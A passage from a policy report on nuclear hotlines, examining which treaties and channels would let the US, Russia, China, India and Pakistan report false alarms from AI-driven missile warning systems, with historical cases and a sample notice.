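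| What misled the system | Unidentified object? | Signs of interference? |
|---|---|---|
| Falling rocket body (October 1979) | Yes | No |
| Simulated attack on live displays (November 1979) | No | Only while the source was unknown |
| Failed chip (June 1980) | No | Only while the source was unknown |
| Sunlight on clouds (1983) | Arguable | No |
| AI model misreads unfamiliar weather | Arguable | Only if officers suspect tampering |
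| AI model deceived by planted data | Arguable | Yes |

Each government also judges for itself whether an event could create a risk of war. As far as the declassified papers show, Washington did not notify Moscow of the serious alarms of 1979 and 1980, although the agreement was eight years old by then. An official who shares Brown's confidence in the system will see no danger of war, and so no duty to report one. Under international law, how the parties apply a treaty is evidence of what it means, so American silence weakens the claim that Article 3 covers internal faults.

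Article 5 is looser and may be more useful. In "other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents", it requires each side to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely, and it allows either side to send or request information. A bomber alert set off by a model fits this fairly well, particularly if engineers can't explain the model's output. Neither side has to send a notice or answer a question, but a sender can cite the article, which may make an unusual message look less like a trick.

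If a malfunction launches an armed missile, Article 2 of the 1971 agreement applies whatever the cause. It requires immediate notice of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and requires the weapon's owner to try to disable or destroy it. Under Article 6, the parties send urgent notices mainly over the leaders' link, because the risk reduction centres did not exist when the agreement was made.

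The American or Russian government therefore has enough legal basis to report an AI false alarm if it wants to, but it can usually interpret its obligations as permitting silence unless a weapon is involved or there are clear signs of tampering.

### The narrower duty between India and Pakistan

In February 2007 India and Pakistan signed an agreement on accidents relating to nuclear weapons. Each must immediately notify the other of an accident with its own weapons that could spread radioactive fallout to both countries or create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement names the foreign secretaries' line and the military operations line as routes for urgent messages.

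This duty applies only if something happens to a weapon. If an Indian AI model gave a false warning of incoming missiles and officers dismissed it, no weapon would have been involved in an accident, so India would not have to explain the error to Pakistan. The duty would apply if the warning led a crew to launch a nuclear missile by mistake.

The difficult case is an alert in which crews follow an order, based on false information, to move nuclear weapons out of storage. The agreement probably does not require a notice, because nothing accidental happens to the weapons. Pakistan might still see the vehicles moving. The government that moved the weapons would have to choose to send a notice, over lines the agreement already names.

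The agreement ran for five years at first, and the two governments renewed it in 2012 and 2017. Anyone relying on it would need to confirm that a later renewal is in force. A separate agreement from 2005 requires advance notice of ballistic missile tests. The missile that India fired into Pakistan by mistake in March 2022 was an unarmed cruise missile, so it fell outside the literal wording of both agreements.

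The Soviet Union also made accident agreements with France in 1976 and Britain in 1977. Both require a country to give immediate notice of an accident or unexplained incident that could lead to the explosion of one of its nuclear weapons. They would clearly cover a mistaken launch of an armed missile. Neither has a clause like Article 3, which covers what warning systems detect.

### What a notice of a planned launch can explain

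The launch-notification agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1988 leaves less room for argument. It requires at least 24 hours' notice of any planned launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile (Federation of American Scientists, *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles*, 1988). The notice goes through the risk reduction centres and gives the date, the launch area and the expected impact area.

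A notice stays valid for four days, and the sender need not send another message if it cancels the launch or postpones it within that time. For a launch from a submarine, the sender need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, so a warning officer who sees a missile rise from that area can't be sure it is the announced one. The impact area is more helpful because radar operators can soon compare it with the missile's course, but the sender decides how large that area is.

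When New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko argued for continuing these launch notices. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), he said the notices let warning officers assess a launch beforehand, so the officers are less likely to mistake it for an attack. A notice can help them identify a launch like the Soviet training launch that alarmed American officers in March 1980.

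Launch notices don't help when a warning system shows a missile that doesn't exist, because there is no notice to match it. The lack of one may even make the false alarm look more threatening. The 1988 agreement doesn't cover accidental launches either, because nobody plans them.

It also does not mention space rockets, and it leaves out other countries, such as Norway, whose research rocket alarmed Russian officers in 1995. Russia and China have had their own launch-notification agreement since 2009, but the United States and China have no such agreement. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on states to give a day's notice of intercontinental, submarine-launched and space launches. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unsound, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

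### What Washington and Moscow still exchange

Until 2023 the centres carried much more than launch notices, because New START required regular messages about the location and status of weapons. Those messages stopped after President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February of that year, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Tandon (2026) reported in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* that the White House spokeswoman answered "Not to my knowledge" when asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep observing the treaty's terms.

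The 1988 agreement has survived because it is separate from New START and has no end date, although either side may leave with twelve months' notice. A month after New START expired, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the launch-notification agreement was working, according to RIA Novosti's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026). RT reported that the foreign ministry, in its August reply to the 41 countries, repeated that Russia sends launch notices to the United States on a mutual basis. Both statements come from Russian officials, but they would have little reason to say the exchange was working if the United States had abandoned it.

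The centres therefore still exchange real messages, which gives the watch officers practice and shows that the equipment works. But the required messages all concern planned launches. A notice of an AI malfunction would be new to the officer who received it, unless the two centres had agreed on a format beforehand.

They have had little opportunity to do so. In a March interview, RIA Novosti's *Сергей Рябков* (2026), Ryabkov said that the two countries were holding no talks on strategic stability, the usual diplomatic term for reducing the danger of nuclear war. He described a recent conversation between officials in Geneva as routine. According to Tandon, the United States had announced in February that it was resuming military dialogue with Russia. That dialogue might be a more promising place to raise the matter.

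### The unsigned US–China memorandum

The United States and China have no equivalent of the 1971 agreement. Their working arrangements concern ships and aircraft that come too close to each other. In 2014 the two militaries signed memoranda on safe behaviour in such encounters and on notifying each other of major military activities, and a year later they added rules for air encounters, according to UDN's *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成*. Officers reviewed the encounter rules in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These talks may help after a near-collision, but they are poorly suited to a crisis in which a warning system has reported missiles.

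A broader arrangement seemed close in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that, after Xi's state visit to Washington, China announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". At the summit, the two countries separately agreed to set up an AI incident channel. The Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

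UDN, relaying the South China Morning Post, noted that the statement did not specify whether the memorandum would create a hotline, set procedures for the existing lines or define the events that should lead to a call. These omissions matter to a duty officer. The White House left the memorandum out of its own list of summit results.

The two militaries' working group on crisis communication then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) confirmed that it was the group's fourth meeting. Two weeks later the memorandum was still unfinished. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*. Experts cited in the same report considered the existing mechanisms suitable for accidental collisions but inadequate for a nuclear crisis.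 In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) still described slow progress and gave no date for a signing.

A signed memorandum would help with an AI malfunction only if it named officers who answer at any hour and listed warning-system faults among the reasons to call. An agreement confined to ships and aircraft could still be useful because it would put officers in regular contact, but it would not specify whom an American officer should call about a false missile alarm. For now, that officer has two telephone lines with no agreed text.

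### Thirty-six pairs, eight hotlines

The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists only eight bilateral hotlines dedicated to reducing nuclear danger. Six belong to the pairs described above, and the other two connect India with China, since 2010, and with the United States, since 2015. That leaves 28 pairs with no listed hotline. Some of the eight may not work, since the institute notes that observers have described some of the links as "moribund".

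Many of the gaps are harmless. Five of the 28 pairs are formal allies: the United States, Britain and France with one another, and North Korea with Russia and with China. Allies talk constantly by other means. Washington and London, for instance, have several direct channels that they have never officially called hotlines. Most of the remaining pairs, such as Britain and India, have no dispute serious enough to make a false alarm believable.

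The most important pair of states without a dedicated channel is the United States and North Korea. They are open enemies, and North Korea has few sensors to check whether an American alert is the start of an attack. Officers of the US-led United Nations Command can telephone the North Korean army at the border village of Panmunjom, and President Trump once announced that he had given Kim Jong Un a direct number. Neither of these makeshift routes can dependably deliver an exact text to a leader within minutes.

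China has a listed hotline with the United States but not with Britain or France. This gap would matter if a Chinese model flagged a submarine launch. A missile rising from the ocean does not show whose submarine fired it, and British submarines carry the same Trident missile as American ones. An American denial would therefore not rule out Britain or France, and Beijing would need answers from all three countries.

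An American malfunction could also alarm Russia and China at the same time. No existing hotline reaches several nuclear-armed states at once, so Washington would have to send Moscow a written message, telephone Beijing, and keep the two accounts consistent. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers at their summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. The leaders promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

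### Matching the malfunction to the channel

The best channel depends on who has to read the message and how soon. Between Washington and Moscow, a prepared notice through the risk reduction centres works well for an event that the other side can see but is unlikely to answer with a launch. A message meant to stop a leader from launching should go over the leaders' link, with a copy through the centres in case one route fails.

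With China, the defence line is better for explaining what forces are doing, and the leaders' line for assuring Beijing that no attack is under way. The embassy can repeat either message in writing. India and Pakistan are so close that a missile might arrive in five to ten minutes, so they should use their military operations line first. It reaches officers who can quickly find out what their own forces are doing.

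| Malfunction | United States and Russia | United States and China | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own system reports an attack; the rival can see nothing unusual | Leaders' link for an urgent question; centres for a later notice. Article 3 may require notice | Defence line; no known duty to notify | Military operations line; no duty unless a nuclear weapon has an accident |
| Forces have moved and the rival can see them | Prepared notice through the centres, copied to the leaders' link | Defence line, then a written copy through the embassy | Military operations line, then the foreign secretaries |
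| A missile has been launched by mistake | Leaders' link first, copied to the centres. Article 2 requires notice if it is armed | Leaders' line and defence line at once | Military operations line at once. The 2007 agreement requires notice if it is nuclear-armed |
| The rival's system appears to have failed | Leaders' link; Article 5 permits a message or a question | Leaders' line | Military operations line, then the foreign secretaries |
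| A third party may be tampering with either side's system | Leaders' link, repeated through the centres. Article 3 requires notice of interference with the sender's own system if it could create a risk of war | Defence line, repeated in person through the embassy | Both telephone lines, repeated in person by diplomats |

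## When calls were made, missed or ignored

In crises, leaders have used hotlines both to explain military moves and to threaten each other. In several emergencies, one side did not call or the other did not answer. The best evidence comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, because the United States has declassified the messages it exchanged with the Soviet Union. For most later cases, the evidence comes from official statements, memoirs and press reports.

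### The hotline in June 1967

On the morning of 5 June 1967, a few hours after the Six-Day War began, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent President Lyndon Johnson a message over the Moscow–Washington hotline. It was the first substantive message since the hotline opened in 1963, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The superpowers backed opposite sides, and neither wanted to be drawn into the war. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) counts twenty messages exchanged by the time the fighting ended on 10 June.

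The message most like a malfunction notice went out on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. American carriers were sending aircraft toward the ship, which Moscow might have mistaken for an American intervention in the war. Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had apparently torpedoed the ship in error and that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied about an hour later that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

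American officials were pleased with this. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, called it "a very successful use of the hot line" in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, and said it had made a big impression on the Russians. In a closed session reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that the link had served the purpose it was invented for.

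The official documents collected in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* make the success look less complete. Johnson's message reached Moscow's operators at 11:24 a.m. Washington time, more than an hour after an American official had telephoned the same news to the Soviet embassy. The fleet's commander had already recalled his strike aircraft at 10:40. His earlier orders had also allowed the pilots to destroy the attackers if necessary, so investigation was not the flight's only purpose. The late and partly untrue notice may still have reassured Moscow, but only Americans have said that it did, and the embassy's report may have helped as much as the hotline.

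The table gives the timing of five Soviet messages, which also shows how long a leader waits for a message's text. All times are Washington time and come from the same collection and the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

| Kosygin's message | Sent | Received by US operators | Reached Johnson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June, demand for Israeli withdrawal | 9:48 | 10:15 | 10:31 | 43 minutes |
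| 8 June, reply about the Liberty | 12:20 | 12:23 | 12:30 | 10 minutes |
| 10 June, threat of military action | 8:48 | 8:52 | 9:05 | 17 minutes |
| 10 June, second message | 9:44 | 9:52 | 10:05 | 21 minutes |
| 10 June, third message | 11:31 | 11:34 | 11:43 | 12 minutes |

Once the operators had a message, translating and delivering it took another 7 to 16 minutes. The earlier time budget for a false intercontinental attack allowed only four minutes for this step, assuming the text was ready in advance. With a 16-minute delay, a notice that reached the duty officers at minute 5 would reach their leader at minute 21, four minutes before the last launch order. Email has shortened transmission since 1967, but someone still has to translate the message and find the leader.

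Replies took longer. In the fastest full exchange on 10 June, Johnson's answer reached Moscow 28 minutes after Kosygin sent his third message. Messages could also be delayed before they were sent. Johnson approved his 6 June message 38 minutes before it was transmitted, according to the notes printed with *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*.

The operators had asked their colleagues in Moscow how to address Kosygin, so Johnson's first message began "Comrade Kosygin". The Soviet ambassador later told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether the President was making fun of them.

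### When nobody called

In the Middle East war of October 1973, Washington and Moscow used the hotline for only part of the crisis. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it on 23 October to complain that Israel had broken a ceasefire, and President Richard Nixon replied the same way. The most dangerous message came by telephone the next evening, when the Soviet ambassador read Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, a letter in which Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might act alone. Around midnight, Kissinger and other officials raised the alert level of American forces worldwide. They did not reply to Moscow until shortly before dawn.

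That silence was partly deliberate, since the officials wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who took notes at the Politburo's meetings, later recalled that the alert baffled the leaders and that they decided not to respond. A rival that detected an alert caused by a faulty AI model would also have to guess the reason for it.

Ten years later, some Soviet officials seem to have feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack. Historians dispute how widespread the fear was. There is no public evidence that either government used the hotline to discuss it, and Washington could hardly have calmed a fear it did not yet understand. It did not have that excuse for staying silent about its own false alarms in 1979 and 1980, because it knew about them.

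India's accidental missile launch is the closest recent precedent for a malfunction that a rival can see. On 9 March 2022, a cruise missile launched from northern India crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. Pakistan's military said its air defences first detected the missile seven minutes before it fell. India reportedly did not use the military operations line to explain, and Pakistan reportedly prepared a similar strike before its officers concluded that something was wrong. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days after the launch, blaming a technical malfunction during maintenance. It later dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures.

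A call could hardly have reached the right Pakistani officer before the missile landed, but it could have helped in the following hour, while Pakistan was deciding how to respond. The Indian officers already knew enough to make the call. They knew that they had launched the missile by mistake, that it was unarmed, and that no others were coming.

### When nobody answered

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged surveillance plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. The leaders' line agreed in 1998 was available, but Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American attempts to reach them. Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, said that in very difficult cases "it is sometimes hard to get the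 Chinese to answer the phone".

Chinese leaders may not have wanted to speak until they had agreed among themselves on what had happened. If so, a malfunction would cause the same delay, because it too would leave the receiving government unsure of the facts. Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained that hotlines to China had rung "kind of endlessly in empty rooms".

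In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry declined, and later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. The line worked and China had received the request. Refusing it let China show its anger at little risk, since no missiles had been launched.

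The India–Pakistan military line first failed and then worked within four days in May 2025. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May in response to a terrorist attack in Kashmir. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who brusquely turned him down and said that a severe response was inevitable. On 10 May, after further strikes by both sides, the Pakistani director telephoned Ghai at 3:35 pm Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5:00 pm. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held, and the two officers spoke again on 12 May.

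Two officers who could give orders used the line to settle an exact time for the ceasefire. It is disputed whether the line did more than that. President Trump claimed that American mediation had produced the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two militaries had arranged it directly. If leaders had already decided to stop, the line was useful for carrying out their decision quickly, but that doesn't show that the conversation changed anyone's mind.

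### Messages that got lost or failed to convince

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks beforehand, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They detected a rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile, and their report reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Analysts disagree about how close Russia came to a serious decision.

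Messages can also go astray inside the receiving government. On the morning of 6 June 1967, Johnson proposed that both countries support a UN resolution calling for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. In the meantime, the Soviet ambassador at the UN accepted a simple ceasefire with no withdrawal, which Kosygin then wanted to get out of. Thompson thought the Americans would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal, and concluded that "the Russians suffered from a communications problem". Simon and Simon (2017) conclude more broadly in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation, and even less effective when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with it.

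A message that arrives promptly may still be disbelieved. On 10 June 1967, Kosygin told Johnson that Johnson's information about Israel halting its operations in Syria was "not borne out". He threatened action, "including military", unless Israel stopped within hours. In the White House Situation Room, Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". The CIA director, Richard Helms, tried to find out through friendly governments what was happening in Syria. Most of those present suspected that Kosygin was right about the Israeli advance, so his disbelief was reasonable.

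Johnson sent a calm written reply but also ordered the American Sixth Fleet to turn toward the eastern Mediterranean. Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* records that Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines following the fleet would report the turn to Moscow at once. Kosygin therefore received a reassuring message and news of a threatening fleet movement on the same morning. Tension eased after Israel accepted UN arrangements for a ceasefire.

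Historians disagree about the hotline's effect that morning. Miller thinks it briefly made the crisis worse. The Australian defence scholar Desmond Ball thought the exchange might have prevented a clash. An article on the History News Network claims that the Soviet threat deterred Israel from advancing further into Syria, but this claim is part of a disputed theory that Moscow had deliberately provoked the war. They all have the same declassified texts to work from, which show what each leader said but not what he would have done without the exchange.

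An American call to Beijing in October 2020 seems to have gone better. US officials had learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reportedly assured his counterpart over the defence line that no attack was coming and promised to call ahead if that changed. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) lists this among the cases where a hotline appears to have eased tension. But a promise to announce an attack in advance is hard to take literally. If the call reassured anyone, it was more likely because the two generals had dealt with each other before.

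### What better equipment could have changed

Most of these failures began with an official's decision, which faster or more secure equipment would not have changed. The table groups the cases by cause.

| Case | Cause of failure | What better technology could have done |
|---|---|---|
| American alert, October 1973 | No decision to explain | Nothing; the silence was partly deliberate |
| Indian missile, March 2022 | No decision to call | Made a prepared notice quick to send, if officers had authority to send it |
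| Aircraft collision, April 2001 | No answer | Delivered a text without waiting for someone to pick up |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Call refused | Delivered a text, but not the conversation Austin wanted |
| Indian strikes, 7 May 2025 | Call refused | Very little; Pakistan knew about the strikes and rejected the explanation |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Notice lost inside the receiving government | Forwarded the notice to the radar crews and required them to confirm receipt |
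| UN ceasefire, 6 June 1967 | Reply delayed while a diplomat acted separately | Kept Moscow and its UN delegation in closer touch |
| Israeli advance, 10 June 1967 | Assurance disbelieved | Supplied independent evidence of what Israel was doing |

A better system for passing on messages would have solved most of the problem only in the Norwegian case. Even there, someone would first have had to add the radar crews to the distribution list.

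The unanswered calls are a good argument for using text. A written notice of a malfunction can inform a minister's duty officers even if he refuses to talk. Text also removes the pressure to respond before his government has settled its position, pressure that may have been the difficulty in 2001. The sender still can't force anyone to read the message, and a government that wanted to show displeasure could leave its terminal unattended.

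Secure equipment can help show that a message really came from the other government, but no receiver in these cases doubted the source. Kosygin knew that Johnson had sent the assurances about Syria, but he disbelieved them because of battlefield reports.

### The case against relying on hotlines

Sceptics point first to how little evidence there is. No government has published a complete list of the times it used a hotline, and officials choose which messages to declassify. Even when the texts are public, as Ruhl notes, nobody can rerun history without the hotline to see what would have happened. Improving relations might also lead two governments both to set up a line and to settle their disputes peacefully, which would make the line look effective even if it had done nothing. Governments may also copy one another's hotlines because a hotline is cheap and brings prestige.

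They also argue that leaders will not use a hotline when they don't want to talk. In a political quarrel, leaders often want to be seen refusing contact, and answering the hotline would undermine that. Taylor and Bean (2022) point out in *Close Calls* that the 1963 agreement did not oblige either side to use the American–Soviet link. They also cite Ball's observation that two of the link's three purposes, limiting a nuclear war and ending one, have never been tested. Ball expected the link to fail if they were. Hotlines are also no longer unusually fast, since officials can now reach one another by mobile phone or encrypted app.

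Ruhl, who works at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, shares several of these doubts but still supports a hotline for AI incidents. He sees China's habit of ignoring calls as a reason to work harder on shared expectations about when to answer.

Miller accepts much of the criticism. He gives further examples of hotlines being used to apply pressure, such as an American message to Moscow during the India–Pakistan war of 1971, which Kissinger said he sent "to keep up the pressure". He also notes that neither side used the link in the tense weeks before the 1967 war. But he still considers a hotline "an insurance policy worth having" because it costs little, leaders may be glad of it even if most crises never require it, and ordinary communications are likely to be even less dependable in a severe crisis.

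Staff at the Institute for Security and Technology developed CATALINK, a proposed text link for the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The institute concedes that hotlines have not solved conflicts, but says they have helped to limit escalation and that fast, secure messages are "undoubtedly a stabilizing factor". The historical record does not support "undoubtedly", and the institute itself lists a "history of ineffectiveness" among the shortcomings of present hotlines. It is more careful about the war in Ukraine, saying only that military and political lines "may continue to play a role" in limiting escalation.

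The insurance argument is better because it can hold even if a hotline rarely helps. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a limited nuclear war that kills a million people, and a 20% chance that such a war escalates and kills a billion. If a hotline able to survive the fighting lowers the chance of escalation from 20% to 19.98%, the expected saving is 0.01 × 0.0002 × 999 million, or about 2,000 lives a year. These numbers are invented, but they show why a tiny benefit could justify the expense. The argument still depends on the hotline lowering the risk, because if threats and misleading messages made escalation 0.02 percentage points *more* likely, the same calculation would give an expected loss of about 2,000 lives a year.

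### Why peaceful outcomes prove so little

A crisis that ended without nuclear war is only weak evidence that the hotline helped, because most crises would probably have ended peacefully anyway. Suppose there have been ten serious false alarms since 1963, each with a 2% chance of causing war without a hotline and a 1% chance with one. The chance of getting through all ten without a war is then about 82% without the hotline and 90% with it, so a peaceful outcome favours the hotline by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 300 alarms without a war to favour it by 20 to 1, even though the hotline in this example halves the risk from each alarm.

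The cases that become public are also a biased sample. If an officer receives a convincing explanation and cancels an alert, both governments may prefer to keep the episode secret. An unanswered call is more likely to reach the press, especially when the caller wants to embarrass the other side. This may make hotlines look worse than they are. But officials who took part in a successful exchange have an incentive to praise it, and nearly all the praise for the Liberty message comes from them.

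On 28 December 1984, a Soviet missile went astray and crashed in Finland. By some accounts, Moscow used the hotline to tell Washington that it had launched the missile by mistake and that it seemed to be heading for Hamburg. If the story is true, it is the best precedent for reporting a malfunctioning weapon while it is still in flight. But the evidence is weak, because the account of the hotline message seems to go back to a British tabloid.

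Experiments could supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers could run the same simulated crisis many times, giving a hotline to only some pairs of teams, chosen at random. They could also include a false alarm caused by an AI model and measure whether a prepared notice made the receiving team less likely to attack. A game with 100 to 200 players might cost $25,000 to $50,000. Players who know that no one will die may take risks that real leaders would not, so researchers would need to interpret the results cautiously.

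## Writing the warning and testing whether it is true

On the earlier timetable for a false missile alarm, a duty officer has about two minutes after first doubting the alarm to get a notice to the rival. Most of the notice therefore has to be written in advance, leaving the officer to fill in only times, places and numbers. The officer who receives it has the harder task of judging whether it is true, because an attacker could fill in the same form.

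### What a notice should contain

In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing in public about the Chernobyl reactor explosion for almost three days. By then, Swedish technicians had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a good model for reporting an accident that nobody yet understands. A government must first report the accident's nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must promptly follow with whatever details it has at that moment, and it may give an "assumed or established cause". It then sends updates until the emergency ends, and it can mark details as confidential.

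A malfunction notice needs a field for intentions, which the convention lacks because nobody would mistake drifting fallout for the start of an attack. The launch notices that Washington and Moscow exchange are a better guide to length than the convention, because a watch officer can read their few fixed fields in seconds.

Governments have also negotiated a common form for reporting cyber incidents. According to CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report*, a UN working group that finished in July 2025 produced a directory of national contact points and an accompanying "Template for Communication". States suggested that such templates include contact details, roles and preferred channels, as Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* records. Two nuclear rivals can settle these details beforehand and leave them out of the notice. They should start early, because the UN template took about a decade.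 *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the idea of a directory to expert reports of 2013 and 2015.

The sample below is for a warning system whose AI classifier displayed an attack at 04:10. Officers rejected the display six minutes later, but by then bomber crews had started their engines and a command aircraft had taken off. All times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) so that neither side has to convert them.

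| Field | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Status | REAL EVENT, NOT AN EXERCISE. Incident 7, message 1, sent 04:17 UTC. |
| What happened | At 04:10 an automated component of our warning system displayed a missile attack. Our officers rejected the display at 04:16. |
| What you may observe | Twelve bombers at Base K started their engines at 04:12. One command aircraft took off at 04:14. |
| Known | Our other sensors detected no launch. No one has ordered an attack. |
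| Not known | The cause. We have not ruled out outside interference. |
| Switched off or recalled | We disconnected the component at 04:16. The bombers will shut down their engines by 04:25. The command aircraft will land by 05:15. |
| What we will not do | No aircraft will take off from Base K before 07:00. |
| What we ask | Confirm receipt by 04:20. Report any sign of interference with your own warning system. |
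| Next message | By 04:30, even if nothing has changed. |

The status line keeps a drill from causing an alarm, and the message number shows the receiver whether an earlier message is missing. The event description refers to an "automated component" because at 04:17 nobody knows whether the model, its input or a cable failed.

The list of movements matters most to a rival that has seen only the engines start, and it has to be complete. If the rival's satellites show fifteen bombers running and the warning lists fewer, its officers will doubt every other line too.

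If the sender separates what is known from what is not, they can correct a guess later without discrediting the facts. Johnson's 1967 message about the USS Liberty, in which he said the aircraft's only purpose was to investigate, would have benefited from this.

The rival can check the recall times. The promise about Base K puts the sender at some risk, because bombers on the ground are easy targets, so a government should probably make it for one base rather than its whole force. A general assurance of peaceful intentions carries no such risk and proves little. The requests are small because a rival asked to stand down its own forces might suspect an attempt to catch it unprepared.

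The last line sets a deadline for the sender. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), the report of a workshop that helped design CATALINK, warns that a long wait for a reply can cause distress and confusion that contribute to escalation. A late update could do the same, so the sender should name a time it is sure to meet.

If officers have not yet rejected the alarm, the notice should contain only the status line, the aircraft movements, the statement that no one has ordered an attack, and the time of the next message.

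### What to leave out

A sender loses little by reporting what the rival can already see or will see within the hour. It should withhold the kind of input that misled the model, the model's confidence score, the software version and the number of sites that run it. Together, those details would help an attacker cause the same fault again.

The line about disconnecting the component may lead the rival to conclude that the sender can no longer detect an attack. If other sensors are still working, the sender can add that it can still detect an attack by other means. If they aren't, it should drop the line and report only the movements. A false reassurance might work once, but the rival would have reason to disbelieve the next notice.

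Players in the exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues discussed a peacetime version of this problem. Rivals that share their procedures for testing AI gain a common way to describe reliability, but a state that shares too much helps its adversary build better systems. The exercise also showed that technical researchers and policymakers used the same words differently. Researchers used "explainability" to mean a set of technical methods, whereas policymakers often meant an expert's ability to tell them how a model had reached its answer. Two governments could therefore agree on what "rejected" and "disconnected" mean without exchanging any test results.

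The sender can also commit to evidence that it isn't ready to release by including a digital fingerprint of its warning log in the notice. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the whole file, and the rival can't reconstruct the log from it. If the sender later hands over the log, the rival can recompute the number and confirm that nobody has edited the file since the notice was sent, though this doesn't prove that the log was genuine to begin with.

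### Text, voice and translation

The workshop's participants disagreed about the best medium. Some wanted voice as well as text, because text can lack nuance and make it hard to connect personally. But phone calls can drift off topic. The participants thought video unnecessary, since it needs far more data and people from different cultures may misread each other's body language. For a malfunction, it makes sense to send the text first and let the leaders talk once both have the same facts. Text sent by duty officers also avoids a problem in one of the workshop's scenarios, in which American and Chinese leaders both want to negotiate but neither will call first for fear of looking weak.

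CATALINK's prototype sends only text, which the recipient translates, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The workshop estimated that starting the device and typing, sending, decrypting and reading a message would take roughly ten minutes at best, including a first human translation. If an officer started at minute 3 of the earlier time budget, the recipient would read the message no earlier than about minute 13. That is soon enough for an intercontinental missile but too late for one launched from a submarine. The workshop proposed that both sides translate a stock of messages in advance. The sample notice suits this well because its standard sentences can be translated beforehand, leaving only the numbers and place names to fill in.

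Negatives are dangerous in a hurried message because, in English, one wrong letter turns "we are not launching" into "we are now launching". "All missiles remain in their silos" does not have this weakness. The workshop also wanted a terminal that would not "auto-correct" words as phones do.

Machine translation can give an officer a rough version of an unscripted message within seconds, but a mistranslation is hard to notice when the sentence is fluent. The Russian word *kontrol* often means checking rather than command, so a sentence about monitoring an aircraft could become one about controlling it. A linguist should compare the translation with the original before anyone briefs a leader on it. Translating the text back with a second program will catch some errors, though both programs may make the same one.

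Diplomats sometimes want ambiguity. After the aircraft collision of April 2001, the United States wrote to China that it was "very sorry" about the pilot's death. Beijing presented this as an apology and released the American crew, while Washington insisted that it had not apologised. Both governments could accept that ambiguity, but the recipient of an ambiguous notice about bombers might read it as a threat.

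### Proving who sent it

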